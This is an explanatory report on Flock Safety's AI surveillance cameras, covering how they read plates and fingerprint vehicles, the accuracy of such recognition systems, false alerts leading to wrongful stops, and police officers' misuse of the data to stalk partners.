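# Flock Safety's AI cameras: how they track vehicles and pedestrians, and how police have misused them

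## What Flock Safety sells and what was reported in June 2026

Flock Safety is a private company in Atlanta that leases roadside cameras, drones and search software to police departments, neighbourhood associations and businesses across the United States. Its main product is the automated licence plate reader (ALPR), a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores each sighting with its time and place. Police search these records to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Some officers have also used them to track wives, girlfriends and former partners. In June 2026 a series of press articles described this misuse and reported that the equipment records much more than plates.

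### From homeowners' associations to police

After a string of break-ins, Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer in metropolitan Atlanta, began asking why the local police had so little evidence. He founded Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they built their first prototype in three weeks at Langley's kitchen table. Their earliest customers were homeowners' associations, which manage shared property in many American housing developments. These associations still made up more than 40% of the business after four years, and police contracts dominated only later.

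Price had a lot to do with this. Around 2017, a plate reader from an established maker such as Motorola cost $20,000 to $50,000, according to Sacra's investor research report *Anduril for your HOA*. Few buyers outside government could pay that. Flock instead charged about $2,500 a year per camera, including hardware, maintenance and updates. Flock keeps ownership of the equipment. The cameras are quick to install because they run on solar power and send their data over the mobile phone network.

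Investors valued Flock at $3.5 billion in February 2022, $7.5 billion in March 2025 and $8.3 billion by April 2026. Gioino also reports that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions, passed $500 million in the first half of 2026, and that more than half of new revenue came from products other than plate readers. Flock had about 1,500 employees in 2025, according to Police1. It cut its staff twice late in 2026.

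### How a plate reader works

According to Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?*, movement triggers the camera, which takes six to 12 frames of the vehicle. Software converts the plate into text and adds the place, date and time. The stored record of one camera's sighting of one vehicle is called a read, or scan. The system then checks the plate against a list of wanted plates, called a hot list, and notifies officers in the area if it matches. Sources for these checks include the FBI's National Crime Information Center and alerts for missing children and missing older people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

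In Oakland, California, 293 plate readers logged more than 638 million reads in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. That is roughly 6,000 a day for each camera, and very few of them flagged a crime. The system also keeps the reads that match nothing, so an officer can later look up where a car has been, even if nobody was looking for it when it drove past.

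Police in Providence, Rhode Island, used stored reads to trace the suspect in a December 2025 shooting at Brown University. They had no name or plate number, only a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. According to Gioino, they searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. They got the plate number from the images, used it to identify a rental company, and traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting.

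How far back such a search can go depends on the retention period, which is how long the system keeps records before deleting them. Flock's default has been 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company announced a cut to seven days, with an exception for evidence tied to a case number. The new standard is due to start on 1 January 2027, but it is only a recommendation, and each customer's contract sets the actual period.

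### The rest of the catalogue

Langley told ABC7 in 2026 that the technology is "pretty simple": a car drives by, the camera takes a still picture, and the software reads the plate. That fits the original product fairly well but leaves out most of what Flock has added since, which BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes at length.

The plate readers also log what Flock calls a vehicle fingerprint, meaning visible features such as colour, damage and roof racks. Condor is a video camera that can pan, tilt, zoom and follow people automatically. Raven is a microphone unit that listens for gunshots and similar sounds and alerts the police. Under the Drone as First Responder programme, a docked police drone flies to the location of an emergency call or camera alert. Flock also leases camera trailers that customers can park where they choose.

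Flock's software connects these devices. FreeForm lets users search for images of vehicles or people by describing them in ordinary words. FlockOS shows the feeds from all the sensors on one screen. Nova links camera records to dispatch logs, jail records, public records and other files.

### The June articles and their sources

The original reporting on misuse came from 404 Media, a technology news site. Its article *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* drew on court records, a previously unreported internal investigation from Dunwoody, Georgia, and a statement from Flock. The court records included a police affidavit about a Florida officer who ran his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times. The article relied on local news for many other cases. It took its national total from *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026),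 a running list that the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, compiles from media reports and public records.

TechSpot's *Flock AI cameras allegedly used by police to stalk ex-girlfriends and partners* (2026) followed on 12 June, summarising 404 Media and local coverage. It gave a figure of at least 18 officers "arrested, fired, or placed under investigation" and relayed a count of 53 municipalities in 20 states that had rejected or deactivated the cameras. TechSpot says investigators told 404 Media that the known cases are the tip of the iceberg, but in the 404 Media article that judgement is the reporter's own.

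The other articles dealt more with the equipment. SlashGear's first piece, on 14 June, described finding a car by its bumper stickers, following it with a drone at up to 60 miles per hour, and searching for a person by clothing. BGR described similar features on 15 June, along with the microphones. It gave Flock credit for logging every search, and cited the Institute for Justice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on the history of abuse.

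Jalopnik's explainer of 16 June took most of its facts from Flock's own pages and warned readers that the company is the main source on its own privacy safeguards. Flock's site mentions secure storage for "CJIS data", a category of criminal justice information that can include biometrics, and Jalopnik inferred that the cameras must somehow be collecting it. That inference is weak because police hot lists are also criminal justice information, and a company that handles them would need such storage whatever its cameras record.

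SlashGear covered the subject again on 18 June in *Flock Camera Controversy*, which was mainly about the nationwide database that lets police search records from other places. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, published on 28 June, covered the widest range of issues, including security flaws, wrongful stops, stalking by officers and Denver's switch to another supplier. It credited 404 Media, the security researcher Benn Jordan, the American Civil Liberties Union and a Denver television station, among others.

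None of these later articles added new records or interviews on the misuse cases. Five of them also come from publications that now share an owner. Static Media, which already ran SlashGear, Jalopnik and BGR, bought Engadget in 2026, according to Chowdhry's *Static Media Acquires Engadget To Strengthen Tech And Auto Content Vertical*. The articles' agreement is therefore weak confirmation. The evidence to check on misuse is in 404 Media's court records, the Institute's list and the local reporting behind both.

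### How many cameras, and in how many places

SlashGear and Jalopnik both put the number of cameras at more than 80,000. That figure was already old in June, since *Policing Pan Opticon* (Bewster, 2025), a Forbes profile of the company, had used it in the August/September 2025 issue. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* reports that Flock was claiming over 120,000 cameras by August 2026. If both numbers cover the same kinds of equipment, the network grew by about half in a year.

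Engadget's figure of more than 100,000 covers plate readers of every make, "with the vast majority coming from Flock". The article gives no source for the figure, but it is consistent with the public map run by DeFlock, a volunteer group that campaigns against the cameras. That map showed more than 117,000 readers when The Washington Informer wrote about it in the summer. On 20 August it showed 133,607, of which 82%, or about 110,000, were Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). Axios (2026) used data from another public map, Finding Flock, to put the total at about 140,000 readers of all makes in September.

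Some of that increase is new cameras and some is old ones that volunteers have only now found. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much is which, because Flock and its competitors do not publish where their cameras are. The gap between the 110,000 cameras that volunteers had mapped and the 120,000 that Flock claimed is about what you would expect from an incomplete map, though Flock may also be counting video cameras that don't read plates. A reasonable estimate for August 2026 is between 110,000 and 120,000 Flock cameras.

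BGR's figure of "more than 12,000 communities" looks like an adding error. Flock Safety (2025) reports more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 police agencies and just over 1,000 businesses as customers, which add up to 12,000. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) gives the same three numbers on its page *Flock Safety*. BGR does not explain its figure, but if this inference is right, the total counts many towns twice, once as a community and once as a police department. About 6,000 is the better number, and it is close to Gioino's "more than 5,000 communities across 49 states".

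### Where the figure of 18 came from

TechSpot attributed its count of 18 officers to various news outlets and linked to 404 Media, which had taken the number from the Institute for Justice. The Institute published its post on 27 April 2026 and raised the total as cases came in. Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of No One, Cops Are Using ALPR Cameras* quoted the post in May, when the total was 14. The Institute's index later listed the post under a title that ended "at Least 18 Times in Recent Years".

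The Institute represents residents who are suing San Jose and Norfolk over the cities' cameras, so it is not neutral. But its list gives the place and date of each case, and usually the officer's name and the make of camera, so others can check it.

The Institute for Justice counted cases in which officers allegedly used plate reader data "to keep tabs on their romantic interests", including current partners, exes and strangers they were attracted to. *US Police Are Using AI Surveillance Cameras to Stalk Partners and Exes* (Hymer, 2026) kept close to that wording, but 404 Media wrote that the 18 officers had used Flock, and TechSpot described the targets only as former partners. The Institute's list covers plate readers of any make. In its later, much longer version, most entries name Flock, one names a Guardian system and several name no make. 404 Media reported that an officer in Bonner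 Springs, Kansas, used cameras made by Leonardo, while the Institute lists his case under Flock.

The Institute's count of 18 left out cases that did not conclusively involve a romantic interest, and it covered only misuse that had reached the press or the public record. Flock told 404 Media that it knew of 15 incidents of abuse, which it called rare against 140,000 monthly active users. Dividing known incidents by all active users gives, at best, a floor for the rate of misuse. By early August, a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had found at least 50 officers charged or accused, with Flock's system involved in 46 of the cases.

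The June articles did not settle how much the system can record about people as well as cars, or who can search the results. They also raised questions about why victims and reporters uncovered so many of the cases when Flock logs every search, and whether police should need a warrant to search.

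## How the cameras identify a vehicle, with or without its plate

Flock has not published the models its system uses to read plates and recognise vehicles, but its datasheets, product pages and patents disclose the system's steps and the features it records. The best evidence of how well this kind of software works comes from academic tests of similar systems.

### From the roadside to the database

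Suppose a white van drives past a reader on a pole. The camera takes six to 12 frames, usually of the vehicle's rear. Some software runs on the camera itself. Stanley (2022) explained in *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that such cameras can monitor a scene constantly but send data only when the software detects something significant. For a plate reader, that means a passing vehicle.

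The camera sends its images over the mobile phone network to Flock's servers. The roadside unit does not keep the records, according to a ZDNET article excerpted by the research blog beSpacific.

Most of the recognition seems to happen on the servers. According to a Flock Safety datasheet, cloud-based software identifies the characters on the plate and analyses attributes such as colour and make. The system then stores the result as a read.

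It is less certain where the system compares the plate with hot lists. An earlier Flock Safety datasheet describes the cloud platform as the source of the alerts, which makes sense if the plate only becomes text on the servers. But Stanley wrote in 2022 that the cameras downloaded fresh lists from the FBI's database twice a day. If he meant that literally, the cameras of that time must also have read plates at the roadside, but he may have meant the system as a whole. Stanley quotes Langley as saying that the nearest officer typically gets an alert within a few seconds.

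### What police can ask for without a plate

Apart from the plate, the van's record consists of its vehicle fingerprint, which Flock also calls a Vehicle Signature. The fine print of the earlier datasheet lists body type, make, colour, the state that issued the plate, temporary plates, and "unique features" such as decals, bumper stickers and accessories. It also lists partial, missing and covered plates, so an officer can apparently search specifically for vehicles without a readable plate.

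Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026) also mentions the vehicle's model, bike racks, trailers and toolboxes, and the ZDNET excerpt mentions direction of travel, damage and aftermarket wheels. According to BGR, buses, trucks and bicycles get signatures too. Stanley pointed out that if police can search for bumper stickers, they can presumably search for political ones, and could then pull up every car with a particular candidate's name on it.

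An officer who doesn't have the full plate can search in several ways, such as by entering the part a witness remembers. Police also put partial plates on hot lists. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes a speaker who said that officers want an alert if any of the characters they entered turn up, and that trainers tell them to check the image against the plate they're looking for.

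Police can also search by picking a vehicle's features from menus. Wired reporters reconstructed part of the police search page from code that Flock's site sends to the browser. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes what they found, including filters for vehicle type, colour and features.

FreeForm lets users search with their own descriptions instead of menus. *Flock FreeForm*, a page on the company's site, gives "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as a sample query, and the ACLU of South Dakota cites another company example, "landscaping trailer with a ladder". Flock's page offers vehicle results from both plate readers and video, but limits searches for people to video feeds. TechRadar's report that free-form searches need a full video camera therefore appears to be wrong for vehicles.

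Police can also search with a picture. Government Technology relayed a company success story from Langley about a Texas agency that had only a side view of a car from a closed-circuit camera. Officers uploaded the still, the software narrowed the results to one car, and they made an arrest within minutes.

Police can also search for patterns across several cameras. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* quotes reporting on a 2024 company presentation that described a "multi geo search" and a way to find vehicles that seem to be moving together.

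### Detection and classification

Vehicle recognition software usually starts with object detection, finding each vehicle in the picture and drawing a box around it. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts boxes for any objects centred there, along with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score. It is fast enough for traffic because it processes the whole image in a single pass through the network.

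Cropping the picture to that box helps with later steps. In *Front-to-Back*, Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026) gave general-purpose AI models a picture of one vehicle and asked them to find it in a second picture. Models set to reason before answering scored 11 to 14 percentage points higher with a crop of the vehicle than with the full street scene.

Next, in attribute classification, a model assigns the vehicle a make, a body shape and a colour from fixed lists. Al-Saddik, Philip and Haidar (2025), in *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images*, measured how well this works on police images from plate readers on highway patrol cars in New South Wales, Australia. The test set had 29,937 images of vehicles with 1,809 different plates.

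From a single image, the best models got the make right 88% of the time, the shape 79% and the colour 79%. When the software took a majority vote over all the images of a vehicle, the figures rose to 94%, 83% and 85%. The researchers suggest that the models misidentify colours because silver and grey look alike in changing light, and shapes because hatchbacks and compact SUVs have similar outlines.

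These numbers may not apply directly to Flock. The Australian cameras are mounted on moving patrol cars, so a fixed camera should get clearer pictures. But the voting used the plate to group images, so it wouldn't help an officer who has no plate. Flock could vote over the six to 12 frames from one pass, but I expect a smaller gain because those frames share the same light, dirt and angle.

Accuracy also depends heavily on training data. When Al-Saddik and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf detector without training it on the police images, it identified the right make only about 2% of the time. Flock was photographing more than a billion vehicles a month by 2022, according to Stanley, so it has had far more images to train on, if it chose to use them.

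The closest thing to a public description of Flock's own method is Flock Group's 2020 patent *System and method for object based query of video content*, which names Langley and Feury as inventors. It describes software that takes in footage from unrelated cameras, identifies the objects in it, and stores each one with its class, its "aspects", confidence scores, time and location. This process matches detection followed by classification. The patent predates FreeForm and may not describe what the company runs today.

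### Searching by similarity

A system with a fixed list of categories can't search for a "landscaping trailer with a ladder" unless someone created those categories in advance. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers (a vector) that represents the content of an image or text. CLIP, a widely used model, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training adjusts both so that matching pictures and captions get similar vectors and mismatched ones get different vectors.

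The software then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means no relation. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

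To run a search, the software turns the officer's words into a vector, compares it with the stored vector of every image, and lists the images from most to least similar. An uploaded photo works the same way. FreeForm probably works similarly, since it accepts phrases that no menu could list, but Flock has not confirmed this. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that the company's plain-language search returns a few dozen relevant images within seconds. Officers can then rate the results, and according to TechRadar the system uses those ratings to refine the list.

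### How accurate these searches are

Vehicle re-identification is the task of finding the same vehicle in pictures from different cameras. Researchers mostly report two scores for it. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is the right vehicle, and Rank-10 is the share in which the right vehicle is in the top ten.

Mean average precision (mAP) also takes account of the vehicle's other images. For one search, the average precision is

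$$AP=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}P(k)\,\theta(k)$$

Here *m* is the number of correct images in the collection, *P(k)* is the share of the first *k* results that are correct, and *θ(k)* is 1 if result *k* is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the collection holds two images of the van and the search ranks them first and fourth. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75, even though the top result was right. mAP is the mean of the average precision over all searches. Rank-1 measures whether the first result would show police the right van, while mAP measures how well the search would find all its sightings.

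Searches that start from a photo do very well on standard tests. *FM-ReID* (2026) reports 98.3% Rank-1 and 87.8% mAP on VeRi-776, a common benchmark. But VeRi-776 is small and uniform. It covers 776 cars that 20 cameras recorded within one square kilometre, between four and five in the afternoon, according to *Mixture of Enhanced-View Experts for Multi-Query Vehicle ReID and A Large-Scale Benchmark* (2026).

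Accuracy drops when conditions change. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (2026) found that leading methods, which score above 80% mAP on their home dataset, dropped by about 15% on a different one. Accuracy figures also depend on the scoring rules. Researchers normally exclude other pictures of the vehicle from the same camera because they are too easy to match. In *Rethinking Multi-Branch and Cross-Backbone Fusion for Vehicle Re-Identification under Foundation-Model Pretraining* (2026), including them raised mAP by three to four points. Any accuracy figure from a vendor would need to be checked for which dataset was used and whether same-camera pictures were counted.

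Searches that start from a description in words are much less accurate. *T2I-VeRW* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLIP-based system for cases in which police have only a witness's description. It reached 55.2% Rank-1 and 26.2% mAP on the paper's own dataset, and 29.2% and 25.3% on an older, smaller one. It still outperformed every system it was compared with.

The top ten results included the right vehicle far more often, in 90% of searches on the newer dataset and 75% on the older one. That is good enough for an officer who is willing to look through a page of images. However, the newer test involved only 545 vehicles, and its descriptions averaged about 50 words. Searching a city's cameras with a five-word description is harder. Flock's model may be better than the academics' models, but nobody outside the company can check.

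Another approach is to have an AI model describe each vehicle in words and then compare the descriptions. *Zero-Shot Semantic Re-Identification for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this on pictures from a driving dataset and reported scores of up to 83.1% Rank-1 and 71.7% mAP. The test compared only machine-written descriptions, so the scores don't show how well a witness's wording would work.

### Narrowing 20,000 vehicles to one

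A few ordinary features can single out a vehicle surprisingly fast. Take 20,000 passing vehicles, about three days of traffic at an average Oakland camera. Assume for illustration that 3% are white vans, 20% of all vehicles have a roof rack, and 1% carry a particular sticker. If these features are independent of one another, the expected number left is

$$20{,}000\times0.03\times0.20\times0.01=1.2$$

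But these features are rarely independent. Vans carry roof racks more often than cars do, so suppose half of the white vans have one. Suppose also that the sticker is the logo of a local contractor with a fleet of white vans, and that 8% of those with racks carry it. The same description would then fit 24 vehicles.

Recognition errors cause a different problem. Suppose the software gets shape and colour right 79% of the time each, as in the Australian single-image results. The other rates in this example are invented. The software wrongly labels 1% of other vehicles as white vans. It detects 85% of real racks and 70% of real stickers, but it also reports a rack on 5% of vehicles without one and the sticker on 1% of vehicles without it.

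| Vehicles left after each filter | Independent features | Correlated features | Independent features, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| White van | 600 | 600 | 568 |
| Roof rack | 120 | 300 | 119 |
| Sticker | 1.2 | 24 | 2.0 |

With errors, the final list still has only about two vehicles, and on average only 0.45 of them actually fit the description. The van that police want has a 37% chance of getting through all the filters (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.85 × 0.70). An officer can't detect either problem from the length of the list.

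Ranking by similarity tolerates errors better than strict filtering, because a van whose sticker the software misses moves down the list instead of disappearing. Flock's FreeForm page quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who used to look through as many as 6,000 hits and can now have "3 cars pop up". The quotation doesn't include how often the right car is among the three.

A larger search also leaves more matches. A search across ten cameras, each with 20,000 different vehicles, would leave 12 matches in the first column and 240 in the second.

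### From one sighting to a route

Police can trace a vehicle's movements by collecting its sightings from separate cameras, sorting them by time and plotting them on a map. A single plate reader cannot follow a vehicle once it leaves the camera's view, as Flock wrote in answers that the City of Bloomington, Illinois, published in 2024. Flock also wrote that its cameras take still images, but the ACLU of South Dakota reports that the company has since announced 15-second clips and live feeds from these cameras.

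An officer can search by description, pick out the right image, read the plate in it, and then easily search for that plate on every available camera. Investigators in the Brown University case worked this way. The description search only has to find the vehicle once. If the van in the example passes five cameras, and each sighting has an independent 37% chance of getting through the filters, the chance that at least one does is about 90%. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, since a sticker covered in mud at one camera is probably still muddy at the next.

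A camera that a commuter passes twice a day records the vehicle 14 times in seven days and about 60 times in 30 days.

If no image shows a readable plate, police have to link the sightings by appearance, and they can easily mistake one vehicle for a similar one. Time and distance rule out some false links. If two cameras three miles apart photograph similar white vans 90 seconds apart, a single van would have had to average 120 miles an hour. Mots'oehli and Babeli note that some re-identification datasets include such information to narrow the search.

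Their own test, which removed those clues, used 500 pairs of pictures from South African roads. Each pair showed a vehicle from the front, then from the rear among at least three candidates. Matching by colour alone was right 47.6% of the time. SigLIP2, a general-purpose image encoder, reached 74.0%, and the best AI model, GPT-5.5, reached 76.6%. They explain that encoders like SigLIP2 learn to group similar content, not to separate individual objects, so these encoders may fail to distinguish two white sedans.

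Flock's cameras would mostly provide rear views, which are easier to match with each other than a front view with a rear one, and newer models may do better than those tested in June and July 2026. Still, errors add up along a route. At 76.6% accuracy per match, a chain of four matches would be entirely correct only about a third of the time, if the errors were independent. A dent or an unusual sticker helps to tell two vans apart, but a contractor's fleet may share the same model, colour, rack and logo. A careful officer could catch many of the mistakes, since the 25 people who took the same test chose the right vehicle from the cropped pictures 92% of the time.

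## How often the readers are wrong, and what a false alert leads to

Matching vehicles by appearance is error-prone, but police also stop the wrong drivers when they have a plate number. The software may misread a character, or read the number correctly but match it to a plate from another state or of another type. The hot list may be out of date or contain the wrong plate. Sometimes the reading and the hot list are both correct, but police draw the wrong conclusion from the sighting.

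### Four cases

In Morristown, Tennessee, a Flock camera misread the plate "LOVEY" as "L0VEY", with a zero in place of the letter O, according to Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. In June 2024 police there held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car.

In October 2023, sheriff's deputies in Sedgwick County, Kansas, detained an innocent couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera failed to distinguish between a temporary plate and a permanent one with the same number. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) includes the case in its list of errors involving fixed plate readers.

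In Colorado, police repeatedly stopped a driver from Cherry Hills Village because a court clerk had confused his plate with a similar one when entering a warrant. Local police could not remove him from the state's crime database, according to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*. Engadget, apparently describing the same driver, blamed cameras that confuse 0 with O, but the court records point to the clerk's error.

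The Range Rover stop that Schneier discusses also began with a bad entry. Someone had recorded a stolen New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, as 34 DTM. Many of the manufacturer's press cars have plates with the same pattern, so Flock's partial matching flagged a journalist's car, whose plate was 34 10 DTM. Police in Minnesota tracked him for days before detaining him. A local officer told him that four other cars with such plates had set off alerts in the state that week.

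Even an accurate read can lead to a mistaken charge, because it shows only that a vehicle passed a camera at a certain time, not what the driver did afterwards. In September 2025, a police sergeant came to the door of Chrisanna Elser, a financial adviser in Denver, with a summons for theft. He said a camera had caught her stealing a package, and told her, "You can't get a breath of fresh air" in that town without police knowing. Elser's truck had driven through the area, but Engadget reports that footage from the truck's own cameras showed she had never stopped there. The authorities eventually dropped the charges.

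### How often the software misreads a plate

Flock has given several accuracy figures. The Institute for Justice cites a company claim that the cameras read 93% of plates correctly, while *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (Hughes, 2026) cites 99%. According to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), Flock told Business Insider that its cameras get more than 96% of characters right in optimal conditions.

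Accuracy per character sounds better than accuracy per plate, because a single wrong character spoils the plate. If the software gets each of seven characters right 96% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole plate right only about 75% of the time:

$$0.96^7\approx0.75$$

A reader that gets 99% of characters right would read 93% of plates without an error. Flock's other two figures would therefore be consistent if the 99% refers to characters. Errors tend to cluster on dirty or badly lit plates, so whole-plate accuracy should be somewhat better than this calculation suggests.

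There is little independent evidence of how often Flock's readers are wrong. In 2021 IPVM, a surveillance research firm, tested Flock's Falcon plate reader and found errors in 10% of its output. Flock disputed the result and stopped selling to IPVM. No independent laboratory seems to have published a newer test, and Flock would not tell Business Insider whether it independently tests its cameras' accuracy.

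The Roseville Police Department in California, a Flock customer, reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 in which the system had flagged a vehicle as stolen or linked to a felony. It found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches. The software read a 9 as an 8, a 3 as a 2 and a 1 as a 4, according to a summary of the records by the public relations firm Red Banyan (*Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*). TechSpot reports that the software misread one resident's plate at least six times, so the misreads probably involved fewer than 1,011 cars.

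Flock blamed the errors in Roseville on a "particularly unique deployment". The city's cameras photograph only the backs of vehicles, some of the hardware is old, and the cameras sit higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. Age, height and distance could well explain many of the errors. The rear view is a weaker excuse, since Flock's plate readers normally photograph vehicles from behind. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* also points out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment.

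Flock said that performance in Roseville had since improved significantly. The police disputed this. In April 2025, after the period the police had analysed, a supervisor told the company that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when most reads are right

The 71% misread rate reported for Roseville comes from a police count of alerts only, which are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all plate reads. Some headlines wrongly applied the figure to all plates.

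Suppose that a share *h* of passing vehicles have a plate on the hot list. The system correctly reads and flags a share *d* of those. It also misreads a share *f* of innocent plates into plates that are on the list. Correct alerts then make up *hd* of all reads and false alerts make up *(1 − h)f*, so the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\text{share correct}=\frac{hd}{hd+(1-h)f}$$

Because *h* is so small, 1 − *h* is almost 1, and the result depends on how *f* compares with *hd*. The table uses invented rates, with one million reads and a detection rate of 90%.

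| Listed vehicles (*h*) | Innocent plates misread into listed ones (*f*) | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

In the top row, the reader wrongly flags only 1 in every 5,000 cars that aren't wanted. But 69% of the alerts are still wrong, because these cars far outnumber the wanted ones.

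Roseville had 2.4 false alerts for every correct one. If the cameras detected 90% of listed plates, *f* would have to be about 2.2 times *h* to produce that ratio. For example, if one car in 10,000 were on the list, the software would have to misread about one innocent plate in 4,600 as a listed one. The true rates can't be calculated without Roseville's total number of reads. Detection may have been well below 90%, since the police also complained that the cameras had missed vehicles, including suspects' vehicles in at least two cases.

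False alerts from misreads are much rarer than misreads themselves, because a wrong number causes an alert only if it happens to be on the hot list. If the software misreads 7% of plates and one read in 5,000 causes a false alert this way, then one misread in 350 matches a listed plate. Longer hot lists and alerts on partial plates make such matches more likely.

Flock's network makes about 20 billion plate reads a month. Hughes calculates that 99% accuracy would mean 200 million mistakes a month, and the Institute for Justice calculates that 93% accuracy would mean more than a billion. Nearly all of those mistakes set off no alert, but they leave a wrong number in the database, so an officer who later searches for the real plate may miss that sighting.

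Alert rates in real cities can be much higher than in the table. Oakland's readers produced more than 1.09 million hot list alerts in 2025, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. With 638 million reads in the city, that is about one alert for every 585 reads, or six times the rate in the top row. Officers were reportedly so overwhelmed that they left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off.

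### Correct reads of plates that should not be on the list

The formula covers only misreads. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) gives some idea of how often the hot list itself is wrong. Its data come from August and September 2025, when Los Angeles police cameras made 210.6 million reads. Only the Axon cameras inside patrol cars had records of what officers did after an alert, so the findings on outcomes exclude Flock's pole cameras.

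Over two months, the Axon cameras flagged 5,911 different plates. In 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the plate matched, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. The alerts also led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles, about two for every false theft record. The Inspector General warned that these outcome records are incomplete and sometimes inaccurate.

The police department attributed most of the 161 cases to other agencies or owners who were slow to clear a plate after a car had been found, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The Los Angeles police's own manual entries expire after three days, but the county sheriff's have no automatic expiry date. The Inspector General's figures don't show how many of the 161 cars officers stopped, so they don't establish 404 Media's claim that police pulled over 161 innocent people.

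Oak Park, Illinois, published figures on police stops that followed a Flock alert. In a typical reporting period, officers released the driver because of a data problem in a third or more of those stops, according to the Institute for Justice. The institute found no other place that regularly reports such errors.

### Stops at gunpoint and weeks in jail

Police often treat a hot list alert as a sign of danger. In Los Angeles, the alert does not immediately show why a plate is on the list, and officers often respond with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and air support, draw their weapons and order people out of the car. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General found that officers used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests.

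False alerts can lead police to hold innocent drivers at gunpoint. When the Institute for Justice first analysed 27 cases since 2018, it found that officers had pointed guns at people in nearly two-thirds of them. In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a misread digit led officers to detain a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back seat.

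The Institute's list has since grown to 37 entries, one of which is Roseville's analysis rather than a stop. The list draws on media reports and court records, so it probably misses many brief, uneventful stops and can't show how often a false alert ends with drawn guns.

Misreads mostly led to frightening stops that ended within minutes or hours. The longest detentions on the list came after police linked the wrong car or person to a serious crime. One man spent 30 days in jail over a road rage shooting in Atlanta, and another spent 12 days in a Florida jail after a Flock camera misidentified his car as one that had fled police.

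In another Florida case, which the Institute dates to April 2026, police arrested a 23-year-old woman over a hit-and-run that had killed three people. She spent 13 days in jail before her lawyer could show that she was innocent. Police later arrested a different driver, whose car was the same model in another colour. Her detention and the later arrest are well established, but the cause of the mistake is less clear. In one account, the Flock camera misread both the colour and the plate of her car. 404 Media, citing the car website MotorBiscuit, instead describes a search for a black Dodge Durango, which is what she drove. She is suing the Florida Highway Patrol, and her lawyer alleges that photographs show no damage to her car, although the arrest report described damage consistent with the crash.

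After an attempted carjacking in 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo but had no plate number. They relied on Flock's vehicle fingerprint, which turned up a different red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one man spent nearly a month in jail. This is the Institute for Justice's account, not a court's finding, and the Institute describes the jailed man as a passenger in one place and as the driver in another.

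### What checking the plate would prevent

None of Roseville's 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because the Roseville Police Department does not let officers stop a car on an alert alone. A dispatcher compares the camera's picture with the plate on the hot list and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted. Officers who find the car must then read the physical plate and confirm the number with the dispatcher. Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington require police to verify plate reader data before a stop, according to Jalopnik, but California does not.

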